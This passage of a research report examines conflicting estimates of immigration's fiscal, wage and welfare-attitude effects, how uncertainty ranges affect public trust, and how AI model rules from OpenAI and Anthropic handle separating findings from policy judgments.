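A year later, the Congressional Budget Office's *Effects of the Surge in Immigration on State and Local Budgets* filled in part of that gap. It estimated that in 2023 the surge added $10.1 billion to state and local revenue and $19.3 billion to spending, a net cost of $9.2 billion, or 0.3% of state and local spending. Figueroa (2025) reported in *Immigration surge cost state, local governments $9 billion in 2023* that schools accounted for $5.7 billion of the costs and that four states spent $3.3 billion on shelter and related services. A broader measure, which adds indirect tax revenue and the burden of crowded schools and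 buses, gave a net cost of $9.8 billion. Arrington's committee used the $9.8 billion figure but called it a "direct" cost, a term the agency uses for the $9.2 billion.

The agency has not combined the two reports, and they cover different periods, so this estimate is rough. The surge had added about 4.4 million people to the population by the end of 2023. If the state and local cost grew in proportion as the surge reached the full 8.7 million, it would be about $18 billion a year, or $0.2 trillion over the eleven years of the federal projection. Subtracting that and the extra discretionary spending from the federal gain leaves about $0.5 trillion, or $0.2 trillion without the effects on the wider economy. On the agency's numbers, all levels of government together probably gain in the first decade, but by much less than the figure Jayapal cited. The estimate could be well off, because shelter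 costs may fall as people settle and school costs may rise as they have children.

Richwine (2024), in *CBO's Estimated Cost of the Border Surge Is Not Meaningful*, argued that the Congressional Budget Office's estimate was so imprecise and incomplete that the agency should not have published one. The agency itself calls its estimates very uncertain, but the omitted effects it could quantify reduce the fiscal gain without reversing it. Its February 2026 outlook is consistent with this, since the agency found that recent government action on immigration had increased projected deficits, mainly because there would be fewer taxpayers. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026) puts that increase at $500 billion over ten years. The outlook isn't independent confirmation, because the same agency made both forecasts, presumably with similar methods.

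The split between levels of government predates the surge. The National Academies found that immigrants' fiscal impact over 75 years was generally positive for the federal government and negative for states and localities. States and localities pay for schools, while the federal government pays for pensions and health care in old age, and immigrants tend to arrive young. In 2011–2013, the average immigrant adult, counting dependent children, cost state and local budgets a net $1,600 a year.

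Cato reports the opposite, a state and local surplus of $6.6 trillion over thirty years. Much of that difference must again come from the children, because Cato counts only immigrant pupils and most immigrants arrive after finishing school. Cato also credits immigrants with the property tax that governments collect because immigration raises house prices. This tax is about 4% of immigrants' taxes, or roughly $1 trillion over the period, and a homeowner who pays more tax on the same house might not see it as a contribution by immigrants.

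### Which migrants

Differences between groups of migrants are at least as large as those between methods. In the UK, Vargas-Silva, Sumption and Brindle (2026), in *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration in the UK*, report that the impact varies substantially by immigration route, and that people with children need to earn more before they make a net contribution. Most of the recent British estimates come from the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government. (Sumption is its deputy chair, so these sources aren't fully independent of each other.)

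The committee first published a figure for a single year, 2022/23. People on Skilled Worker visas made an average net contribution of £16,300 each, compared with about £14,400 for a working British adult (The National, 2024). Almost all the visa holders were of working age, and the visa requires a job that generally pays well, so a good result in a single year was almost inevitable.

The Migration Advisory Committee's *The Fiscal Impact of Immigration* (2025) estimates the lifetime fiscal impact of Skilled Worker visa holders who arrived in 2022–23. EIN's *Skilled Worker visa route is "clearly fiscally positive" for UK* puts the total at +£47 billion. In The Spectator, Shipley reports the committee's finding that the best-paid 30% of these workers account for 72% of that total.

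The Migration Advisory Committee (2025) also applied its lifetime model to the partner visa. Shipley quotes its estimate that the average applicant on that route will cost the public finances about £109,000. Both results depend on how long people stay, which the committee examined in May 2026 using administrative records. It found that higher earners were more likely to leave than care workers and lower-paid migrants. EIN (2026) reports that the committee expects this to change the estimates for particular groups but not the positive average for skilled workers who meet the salary thresholds.

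Danish figures show the same spread within a single year. In the Finance Ministry's *Indvandreres nettobidrag til de offentlige finanser i 2018*, immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants cost a net 31 billion kroner (about €4 billion), of which 24 billion was for people with origins in the Middle East, North Africa, Pakistan and Turkey. Western immigrants and their descendants contributed a net 7 billion. Immigrants who had come to work, a group that includes non-Western workers, contributed 9.4 billion after the ministry subtracted the costs of their families. So the claim that non-Western immigrants cost Denmark money is true of the group as a whole but not of everyone in it, such as an Indian engineer who came to work.

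The Danish figure also depends on the year, though it remains a net cost. Finansministeriet's *Indvandreres nettobidrag til de offentlige finanser i 2016* (2019) puts the net cost of the non-Western group at 35 billion kroner for 2016. The figure was 33 billion for 2017, in the edition published by Folketinget, and 27 billion for 2019. Rising employment explains part of the early fall. The 2019 figure was still the latest in early 2025, according to a parliamentary reply from Finansministeriet.

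Copying the headline figures from the Danish editions into one series will understate the improvement. The edition for 2015 gave a cost of 36 billion, but the next one described 2016's 35 billion as a fall of nearly 3 billion, which implies about 38 billion for 2015. Different price levels or revised methods could explain the gap between the two figures for 2015.

Van de Beek and colleagues used detailed data on the whole Dutch population to estimate the discounted lifetime contributions of immigrants living in the Netherlands in 2016. The balance was positive for labour migrants and negative for people who came to study, join family or seek asylum. In an earlier report, the same researchers estimated averages of +€125,000 for labour migrants, −€75,000 for students, −€275,000 for family migrants and −€475,000 for asylum migrants.

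A Leiden University study of 15 European countries seems to contradict the Dutch result. NL Times reports its finding that immigrants burden public finances less than natives do. In the study, both groups took out more than they paid in, but the shortfall was smaller for immigrants. The Netherlands wasn't among the 15, though the researchers expect a similar picture there.

The answer depends heavily on whether an analyst compares immigrants' fiscal balance with zero or with that of natives. When a government runs a deficit and the analyst divides all its spending among residents, the average resident has a negative balance, so "immigrants cost more than they pay" and "immigrants cost less than natives" can both be true. The Leiden finding therefore does not refute the Dutch one. It also covers immigrants as a whole, including the workers from central and eastern Europe whom the researchers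 had particularly in mind, and an overall average can be favourable even if asylum migrants have a large lifetime cost.

### Where the disagreement is about facts

Setting out the choices behind the estimates shows how few of them measure the same thing.

| Estimate | People counted | Years and budget | Children born in the country | Shared costs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | All immigrants in the US | 2013, all levels | Dependent children | Equal share | −$279 billion |
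| National Academies | All immigrants in the US | 2013, all levels | Dependent children | None | Above −$50 billion |
| Cato Institute | All immigrants in the US | 1994–2023, all levels | No | None | +$14.5 trillion |
| Cato Institute | All immigrants in the US | 1994–2023, all levels | Young and adult | None | +$7.9 trillion |
| Congressional Budget Office | US surge of 2021–2026 | 2024–2034, federal | Yes | Left out, except interest | +$0.9 trillion |
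| Congressional Budget Office | US surge, arrivals since 2021 | 2023, state and local | Not the main cost | Some general services | −$9.2 billion |
| Finansministeriet | Non-Western immigrants in Denmark | 2019 | Descendants of all ages | Not compared here | −27 billion kroner |

Most of the conflict between the American rows disappears once the columns match. With shared costs left out and children included, the National Academies still found a small shortfall for 2013, while Cato found a surplus in every year. This is partly because Cato's second row includes immigrants' grown-up children, who pay taxes. Cato also changed how it measures taxes and medical spending. Those changes may be right or wrong, whereas including children is a choice about whom to count.

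Another factual dispute is how immigration affects interest rates. Cato suggests that immigrants may lower the government's borrowing costs, because a government with less debt pays less to borrow. The Congressional Budget Office projects that the surge will raise interest rates, because more workers and more demand for housing increase the return on capital. Data could in principle show which effect is larger. The answer would not reverse the federal result for the surge, because the agency's forecast already includes higher interest payments.

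The lifetime balance of people without legal status may be the hardest to settle. Cato estimates that they reduced deficits by at least $1.7 trillion from 1994 to 2023, mainly because the law bars them from most benefits. Di Martino instead forecasts the lifetime cost of the surge population. Anyone making such a forecast has to assume how many people will gain legal status, and with it a right to a pension. That number depends on future laws, so better data on past taxes wouldn't settle it.

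### What an answer on costs has to name

An assistant has to state the country, the group of migrants, the years the estimate covers, the level of government, and whether the figure includes children and a share of costs such as defence. These all meet the rule for choosing conditions, because changing them can turn a gain into a loss or alter its size severalfold. In Britain, for example, the estimates for skilled workers and partner-visa holders have opposite signs. The assistant should state the discount rate only when the figure covers a lifetime and a reasonable change in the rate would change the figure's sign.

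An assistant can state most of these conditions in ordinary sentences. If an American asks whether immigrants cost taxpayers money, it could answer: "The 2021–2026 surge in immigration is projected to reduce federal deficits by about $0.9 trillion through 2034, but it cost states and cities about $9 billion in 2023, largely for schools and shelter. For all immigrants over the past thirty years, the net effect on public finances is positive if you leave out defence and similar costs. It is probably negative if you assign immigrants an equal share of those costs and also count the costs of their US-born children."

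## Whether uncertainty ranges inform readers or cost trust

The Congressional Budget Office calls its estimates of the immigration surge very uncertain, but politicians repeat the $0.9 trillion figure without that caveat. An assistant could instead give an *uncertainty range*, the lowest and highest values that the evidence reasonably allows, and name the source of the uncertainty. This helps only if the range covers the errors that matter. Developers may also worry that people will trust an answer less if the assistant expresses doubt.

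### What a confidence interval leaves out

A figure about immigrants can be wrong because a survey happened to question an unusual set of people, which is *sampling error*, or because the data are missing or poor, as when interviewers skip asylum hotels. It can also depend on the analyst's choices, such as which workers or comparison cities to use. The usual 95% confidence interval covers only sampling error. If a survey were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value, provided the survey could reach everyone and measured the right thing.

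For a share *p* from a simple random sample of *n* people, the interval is roughly:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

One estimate puts non-citizens at 12% of the population of England and Wales. If it came from 10,000 interviews (the sample sizes here are invented), the interval would run from 11.4% to 12.6%, and non-citizens' imprisonment rate would be between 0.98 and 1.10 times that of citizens. With 100,000 interviews, the interval would narrow to between 11.8% and 12.2%, and the ratio to between 1.02 and 1.06, which seems to prove that non-citizens are overrepresented in prison. But more interviews make the estimate look more precise without correcting for people both surveys missed. If the true share is 14% once those people are counted, the ratio is 0.87, and both the share and the ratio fall outside the ranges from either survey.

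### Miami after the boatlift

Economists have argued for decades about how the Mariel boatlift affected wages, and their dispute shows how analysts' choices can change the result. The boatlift brought an estimated 125,000 Cuban refugees to Florida between April and October 1980. In 1990 the economist David Card compared wages in Miami with those in similar cities and found hardly any effect, which many people took as evidence that immigration doesn't lower pay.

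Borjas (2017), in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking at a narrower group. At least 60% of the refugees had not finished high school, so Borjas examined only non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 without a high school diploma. Their wages fell by 10 to 30%.

Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov objected to that selection. They added women, teenagers and Hispanics who weren't Cuban, and found no clear fall. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Borjas (2016) answered that at least a third of those Hispanics were immigrants who arrived in the 1980s. He also objected that most of the 16- to 18-year-olds were still at school, so counting them as dropouts was a mistake. He seems right about the teenagers, but leaving out women is harder to defend if the question is what happened to low-skilled workers in Miami.

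Clemens and Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, found a problem with the data rather than the choice of group. The racial make-up of some very small Miami samples in the Current Population Survey, the US government's main survey of workers, had changed for reasons unrelated to the boatlift. In the March survey, the black share of Miami's low-skilled workers jumped from 36.3% in 1978 to 63.0% in 1979. Black men earned less than white men, so average pay in the sample would have dropped even if nobody's wage had changed.

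In *Still More on Mariel* (2017), a reply to an earlier version of their paper, Borjas pointed out that the black share stayed level from 1979 to 1983, when wages fell most. He also recalculated the results, adjusting for race. The table gives the change in Miami dropouts' pay relative to all other cities in the data, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Data | 1981–83 | 1984–86 | 1987–89 | 1990–92 |
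|---|---|---|---|---|
| March survey, weekly pay | −11% | −22% | −18% | +6% |
| Monthly surveys, hourly pay | −5% | −4% | −11% | +2% |

Borjas concludes that the basic finding survives, which is fair with respect to its direction. But the original estimate from the March survey for 1984–86 was a fall of 32%, so the race adjustment removed about a third of it. The monthly surveys show a much smaller fall, which for those years is too small to distinguish from zero.

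Borjas concedes that a researcher can influence the answer by picking the comparison cities. To remove that influence, he compared Miami with all 123,410 groups of four cities that can be drawn from the other 43. In the March data, the typical fall in the years up to 1986 was about 16%, and 95% of the results lay between 8% and 22%. In the monthly data, the typical fall was 5%, with a range from 1% to 10%.

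This method handles the choice of comparison cities well, but not the other choices. All 123,410 comparisons use the same few men in Miami, so if that sample is unrepresentative, it will skew every result, and adding more comparison cities won't reveal the problem. Peri and Yasenov's objection was about whom to include in the sample, which this method doesn't address.

The choice of workers also matters because the boatlift's effect differed by education, which neither side disputes much. Borjas and Joan Monras found in a later paper, quoted by the Cato Institute, that the boatlift lowered dropouts' wages but raised those of workers who had finished high school. The question "Did the boatlift lower wages in Miami?" is therefore underspecified even for someone who accepts all of Borjas's methods. It also covers only one city in 1980, so an assistant shouldn't present the answer as the effect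 of immigration on wages in general.

### Seventy-three teams with the same data

The economists in the Mariel dispute chose their own data and had earlier conclusions to defend. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) avoided both problems in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*. They gave 73 teams (161 researchers) the same international survey data on what people think governments should provide, such as pensions, health care and help for the unemployed. The data covered 31 countries and up to five years between 1985 and 2016. Every team tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for such policies, and everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found.

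The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models with numerical results, and no two were identical. Slightly more than half the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew two conclusions, one for each measure of immigration, which made 89 altogether. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 held that the data couldn't test it. (The paper prints the 23 as 28.5%, but it is 25.8%.)

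A user who asked an assistant this question could therefore get a "yes", a "no" or a "can't tell", each based on a competent team's analysis of the same data. Each model had its own confidence interval, but none of those intervals accounted for the possibility that another team would have analyzed the data differently.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, though, because most of the estimates cluster around zero. Based on figures in a later analysis of the same experiment, the middle 80% span only about 0.12 standard deviations of support for social policy. "Probably little or no effect, and researchers disagree about the direction" would be a decent summary and more informative than a list of 1,253 results.

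Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The teams could measure immigration as the share of immigrants in a country or as the yearly change in that share, and support for policy by any of six questions, on topics from jobs to housing. Attitudes to pensions and to unemployment benefit might well respond differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate the normal situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that look suitable for testing it.

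Where Engzell is right, an assistant can fix the problem by stating which policy and which measure of immigration its answer refers to. But that would not have removed most of the spread in the results. Breznau and colleagues catalogued 107 common decisions and characteristics of the teams and still could not explain 95.2% of the variation in the numerical results. Later work suggests that the choices matter more in combination than one at a time. This limits the rule proposed earlier for choosing conditions, because changing one condition at a time can miss an answer that reverses only when three change together. A range conveys that kind of uncertainty better than a list of conditions does.

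### Whether the researchers' politics mattered

Before the teams saw the data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no sign that these views explained the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same experiment and found that they did. After they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines and experience, teams that favoured immigration estimated effects 0.085 higher than teams that opposed it, on a scale where most estimates lie close to zero.

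They explain the different result by pointing out that the first analysis compared teams with similar statistical models. A researcher's politics would affect the result through the choice of model, so holding the model constant hides the effect. Five design choices, among them how to measure immigration and which countries to include, accounted for 68% of the gap. Other participants, who saw descriptions of the models but not the results, also rated the models of both committed camps lower than those of the moderates.

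Still, the evidence is limited. Only nine of the 71 teams were classified as anti-immigration. The raw averages barely differed, at 0.014 for the pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for the anti-immigration teams. The gap became large only after the adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau call the finding exploratory.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, then argued that the result depends entirely on a coding error. The way the original paper sorted disciplines effectively excluded four teams, with 80 estimates that contradicted the hypothesis, and including them makes the effect statistically insignificant. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes their finding that 81 of 84 alternative models showed no detectable effect. In a comment below the post, a reader points out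 that some libertarians like immigration because they expect it to weaken support for the welfare state, so it isn't obvious which result a pro-immigration researcher would want.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was any coding error. Their original paper included its own set of 883 alternative models, and 88% of them showed the effect at a fairly lenient threshold. In the June version of the reply, they add that their critics have checked more than ten studies and never found one robust, which they take as a sign that the critics are biased. This argument is weak because people tend to check studies they already doubt, and it has no bearing on the four teams.

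Each side ran many reasonable models on the same 71 teams, and the two sets of results conflict. Because the effect depends on how one classifies four teams, an assistant shouldn't repeat it as established. It especially shouldn't tell a user who dislikes a finding on immigration that the researchers' politics explain it.

### What a range does to trust

The best evidence on how readers react comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, one of them about migration. In that one, a national British sample read an invented news article reporting that 101,000 more people had come to the UK from the EU in 2017 than had left. Some readers saw only that number. Others saw it with a range (68,000 to 132,000), with "±33,000", with the word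 "around", or with a sentence saying that the exact figure was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

With the range, readers rated the number as more uncertain than the bare figure (5.27 against 4.47), and their trust in it did not fall significantly. Stating the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number from 3.90 to 3.28. The word "around" did not affect trust, and readers did not recognise it as a sign of uncertainty. No version changed how much people trusted the civil servants behind the statistics.

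Pooling the four experiments gives more precise estimates. Each effect size in the table is the difference in people's ratings compared with the bare number, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

| Outcome | Central figure with range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (no clear effect) | −0.21 |

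A range therefore reduces trust only slightly. An effect of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen reader of the bare number would be more trusting than a randomly chosen reader of the range about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the statement in words, it would be about 65%. This loss of trust may not be a drawback, because someone who learns that a figure might be off by a third *ought* to rely on it a little less, as van der Bles and colleagues point out.

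The format of a range affects whether it lowers trust. In the third experiment, on a fall in British unemployment, a range without a central figure did lower trust in the number, and so did "±99,000". The central figure followed by "range between 17,000 and 215,000" did not, even though that range is very wide. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range made no difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People apparently notice a range but can't tell whether it is wide, so an assistant should tell them.

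The result held outside the laboratory. In October 2019 the *BBC News* website showed readers one of three versions of a live article on unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who read "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" found the figure slightly more uncertain than those who read "3.9%", but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a much larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, used COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Showing uncertainty slightly lowered trust in the number but did not lower trust in its source.

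Averages can hide opposite reactions to an uncertainty range. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older American studies of environmental risks in which a range made the government seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, and dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused less-educated women and reduced their trust, while better-educated women mostly wanted to see it. An assistant with a very wide public has more readers of both kinds than a statistics office does.

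These experiments also differ from the answers this report is about. The migration range didn't change the direction of the finding, since EU migration was adding to the population at both 68,000 and 132,000. The BBC range allowed for a small fall in unemployment, from 3.8% to 3.7%, but the article still described the change as a rise. A range for non-citizens' imprisonment rate can go from below the citizens' rate to above it, and readers may find "somewhat less or slightly more" much more irritating than "between 68,000 and 132,000". The source in the experiments was also always a statistics office or a news article, never a chatbot, which has less of a reputation.

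### What a chatbot means by "likely"

Expressing uncertainty in words may reduce trust more than using numbers does, and the words are often unclear. Kejriwal (2026) reports in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* that a chatbot might use "likely" for a probability of 80% while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%. The reader would then think the statement has about a 35% chance of being wrong, when the chatbot meant 20%.

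The article's text offers the 80% and 65% as an example, though its headline presents them as a general fact about chatbots. The study behind the article is more cautious. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE-4 with people, and found that the GPT models matched human usage for only some words. Those models are now very old. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested a range of models against a benchmark that combines 20 studies of human readers, and found them largely consistent with it. The models put the words in the right order and agreed with people at the extremes, but a few did no better than chance at translating words into numbers and back.

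A typical model probably interprets "likely" much as people do, but it may not use the word that way about its own answers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that went with each phrase when models answered exam questions. For GPT-4o on science questions, it was 0.84 for "confident" and 0.36 for "very likely". For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, it was 0.997 for "likely" and 0.008 for "highly likely". Figures that extreme may come from phrases the models rarely used, but they give little support for relying on the words alone.

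Putting the number next to the word solves most of this. "Likely (about 80%)" means the same thing to both sides, even if they would have used the word differently. The word is still useful, because people who see only a range can't tell whether it is wide. If a source gives a range, the assistant should quote it. If none does, the assistant would do better to describe what is missing from the evidence than to make up a number like "80%", which would make a vague feeling of confidence look precise.

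### False certainty and picking an end

The economist Charles Manski has long argued against what he calls "incredible certitude", the habit of reporting a single figure that holds only under assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year projections for new laws are one of his standard examples. He wants analysts to start from assumptions most people accept, report the range these allow, and then show how stronger assumptions narrow it.

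The Mariel studies support him. An assistant that retrieved Card's study would say that the boatlift had no effect on wages, and one that retrieved Borjas's would say that it cut them by up to 30%. Both would sound certain, so a user who tried both would reasonably conclude that neither was reliable. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* makes the general point that the public readily accepts imprecise results that agree, while results that look precise but contradict each other damage the credibility of research.

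The worry on the other side is that readers will remember whichever end of a range suits their views. Someone who wants less immigration may remember the 30% while someone who wants more remembers the zero, and both can cite the same assistant. Van der Bles and colleagues mention some evidence for this, from research in which Americans' existing beliefs about climate change or gun laws affected how they read ambiguous ranges on those subjects. In their own migration experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in general, but a range affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. That result is reassuring about trust but provides little evidence about which number people remembered. Researchers could test this directly by asking readers for their own best guess afterwards and checking whether the two groups had moved closer together or further apart.

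Giving a single figure doesn't stop readers from picking the number they prefer, because a reader who dislikes it can search for another. A range at least shows them the end they dislike. But a range, unlike a single figure, can make both ends seem equally credible when one is much less plausible. An assistant should therefore give a central figure whenever the evidence supports one, and explain which end is likelier and why.

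An assistant also shouldn't give a range when the figures at each end rest on different assumptions. The National Academies' two figures for immigrants' shortfall in 2013 are $50 billion and $279 billion, and the gap comes from how one assigns shared costs. "Between $50 billion and $279 billion" would suggest that the truth lies somewhere in the middle, so the assistant should give both figures and state the assumption behind each.

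If someone asks whether the Mariel refugees lowered wages in Miami, an assistant could reply: "They may have lowered wages for the least educated workers, but economists disagree. For non-Hispanic men without a high school diploma, estimates for the mid-1980s range from almost no change to a fall of about 30%, depending on the survey and on how researchers adjust for changes in the sample. These men's wages had recovered by 1990. Studies that include women and non-Cuban Hispanics find little or no fall."

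## Whether findings can be kept apart from policy conclusions

Even if economists agreed on how the Mariel boatlift affected wages in Miami, no one could tell from their figure whether the United States should have let the refugees in. The full answer proposed earlier therefore puts any remark about policy on a separate line. This format is based on the assumption that an assistant can report what happened without favouring a policy. Some philosophers of science doubt that anyone can do this completely, and the rules that AI companies write for their models only partly address the problem.

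### The missing premise

The argument for separation goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morals move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. A policy conclusion doesn't follow from a crime rate or budget balance alone, because it also needs a premise about what matters.

The Migration Advisory Committee estimates that the average applicant for a British partner visa will cost the public finances about £109,000 over a lifetime. Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, both accept this estimate. Anna thinks the government should admit people's partners only if other taxpayers don't have to pay for them, so she wants to raise the income requirement for couples. Ben thinks citizens should be able to live in their own country with the person they married unless the cost is enormous, so he wants to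 scrap the requirement. They disagree about how large a cost to other taxpayers justifies keeping a couple apart, and better data on taxes wouldn't settle that.

The figure still matters to both of them. Suppose Anna would accept no cost and Ben would accept up to £300,000 per applicant. If the committee lowered its estimate to £60,000, neither would change sides. If it found a small gain instead, Anna would drop her objection and Ben's view would stay the same. A corrected figure changes the minds only of people whose limit lies between the old figure and the new one. Few people have such a precise limit, and many care about immigration for reasons other than money, but this simple model helps explain some puzzling experiments described below.

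An assistant can discuss the effects of a policy while keeping findings separate from policy conclusions. For example, it can say that a higher income requirement would probably reduce the average cost per applicant and would also keep more couples apart. Both are empirical claims, and Anna and Ben could each use them.

### Values that enter before the answer

Values can also shape the finding itself. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

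Suppose the data make it 80% likely that a certain group of immigrants commits more burglaries than natives (again an invented figure), and someone asks an assistant whether it does. A wrong yes smears innocent people, and a wrong no hides a problem from possible victims. Let *a* be the harm of a wrong yes, *b* the harm of a wrong no, and *p* the probability that the group does commit more burglaries. Answering yes does less expected harm if:

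(1 − p) × a < p × b, or p > a / (a + b)

Two people can have the same data and give different answers without either making an error. One who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad needs a probability above 50% and would answer yes, while one who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad as the other mistake needs more than 90% and would not.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report its probability and leave the decision to others. An assistant that reports "about 80% likely" lets both readers apply their own standard, and an uncertainty range does much the same. Rudner had anticipated this reply and objected that a scientist who reports 80% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80%. That is true, but an error of a few points usually does less damage than a wrong yes or no.

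Heather Douglas made the objection harder to answer. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), she pointed out that researchers make similar decisions much earlier, for instance when they classify ambiguous data. In one of her cases, from research on the chemical dioxin, pathologists read the same slides of rat livers differently. Somebody has to decide whether a borderline slide shows a tumour before anyone can report a probability.

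The Texas homicide data have the same problem, because the result depends on how researchers classify a small number of people with no immigration record. Douglas thinks values can properly affect how much evidence someone demands, but are never a reason to think a result is true.

The decision whether to count immigrants' children depends more openly on values. Cato leaves out those born in the US partly because they are Americans, which is a view about which group they belong in. The choice of comparison group also involves values, since an analyst who compares Mexican and Central American prisoners only with white US-born ones has treated white Americans as the norm. An analyst who adjusts for age also chooses to answer one legitimate question rather than another.

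But values matter much less once someone has fixed the question. Whatever their own views, analysts have to count immigrants' children when estimating what governments would have saved if the immigrants had never come, and leave them out when estimating how much people born abroad pay in and take out themselves. Both questions have factual answers, and the value judgement lies mostly in choosing between them. So the objection from Rudner and Douglas doesn't turn the findings into opinions, though it does mean that a list of true findings can favour one side.

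One reply is that an assistant should state the choice so that readers can contest it. Someone who reads "this leaves out immigrants' US-born children" can object or ask for a figure that includes them. This is the best argument I know for stating conditions, because it applies even to readers who distrust whoever made the choice.

Stating the method still leaves much unanswered, though. A reader who objects to leaving out the children can't recalculate the balance, so the assistant needs to give the figures with and without them, and it has to choose which to put first. Even researchers who study analysts' choices can't identify all of them, as the experiment with 73 research teams showed. Describing how an analyst measured something also doesn't tell readers what nobody measured. For example, a net fiscal contribution leaves out everything immigrants themselves gain by moving, which is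 probably the largest effect for many of them.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic draw the line

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec treats factual and moral questions differently. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should rely on evidence and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should call slavery wrong. OpenAI also counts "selective emphasis" as a way of steering users, which covers at least part of Douglas's worry.

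OpenAI's closest example to an immigration question is "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?" The approved reply gives the case for higher taxes (revenue for public services, and fairness) and the case against (less investment, slower growth, money moving abroad). It ends by describing the decision as a balance between revenue, economic impact and values. That ending is sensible, but the reply contains no figures. Economists have evidence on whether a given tax rise reduces investment, yet the reply presents this as something that "opponents suggest". A reader can't tell which of the arguments are matters of taste and which could turn out to be false.

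The October 2026 version still calls for objectivity. According to Infobae, users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model must not infer one from what the person seems to want to hear. In an example that Mowshowitz quotes, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies. The good reply explains what the decision does and how supporters and critics view it, while the bad reply is a complaint that the court's conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs. By the same reasoning, someone who has told ChatGPT they want less immigration should get the same crime figures as anyone else.

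Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, instead distinguishes questions by whether there is consensus on them. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company says that Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". One trait that it has used in training is to offer information or different perspectives on topics such as immigration policies without taking sides. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which describes the character and values that the company wants Claude to have, keeps the consensus test.

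This test works better for disputed findings than OpenAI's split. The boatlift's effect on wages is a factual question, but economists dispute the answer, and an assistant that gave only the best-supported one would hide that dispute. Under Anthropic's rule, it should present both sides, as it would for a moral disagreement. But the rule doesn't specify whose consensus counts. Researchers broadly agree that immigrants in the United States are less likely to be in prison than the native-born, while the public disagrees about immigrants and crime. If Claude treated public disagreement as a lack of consensus, it would present a well-supported finding as one of two perspectives.

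Other parts of the constitution count against that reading. Anthropic asks Claude to be factually accurate and comprehensive on politically sensitive topics, and to hold calibrated views even when they conflict with those of official bodies. It forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It also calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice", which fairly describes Google's overview about evicting council tenants.

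### "Is immigration bad for the country?"

Many people ask whether immigration is bad for the country, and neither OpenAI's rule nor Anthropic's settles how an assistant should answer. "Bad" calls for a value judgement, but most people who ask also want to know about crime, wages or taxes. OpenAI wants its model to lead with the best evidence on factual questions and avoid taking a stance on moral ones, but doesn't explain what to do when a question is both. Anthropic's rule would probably lead its model to give several perspectives, since there is neither factual nor moral consensus on the question. But the rule doesn't specify which effects to include, or whether "the country" includes the immigrants who already live there.

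The worst available answer is the easy one that copies the tax example and says that supporters believe immigration helps the economy, while critics believe it increases crime and strains public services. It presents claims that could be checked against data as the opinions of two camps, so a reader learns only that people disagree. OpenAI's instruction to give each view attention in proportion to its evidence helps a little, but a model can follow it without reporting any numbers.

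An assistant does better to separate the findings from the judgment about whether immigration is bad for the country. It could tell a British reader: "In England and Wales, non-citizens receive convictions and cautions at about the same rate as citizens. Skilled workers who arrived in 2022–23 will probably pay more in tax over their lifetimes than they cost, while the average person on a partner visa will probably cost more than they pay. Whether that makes immigration bad for the country depends on how you weigh money against things like family life, and on effects these figures leave out, such as those on housing and the immigrants themselves."

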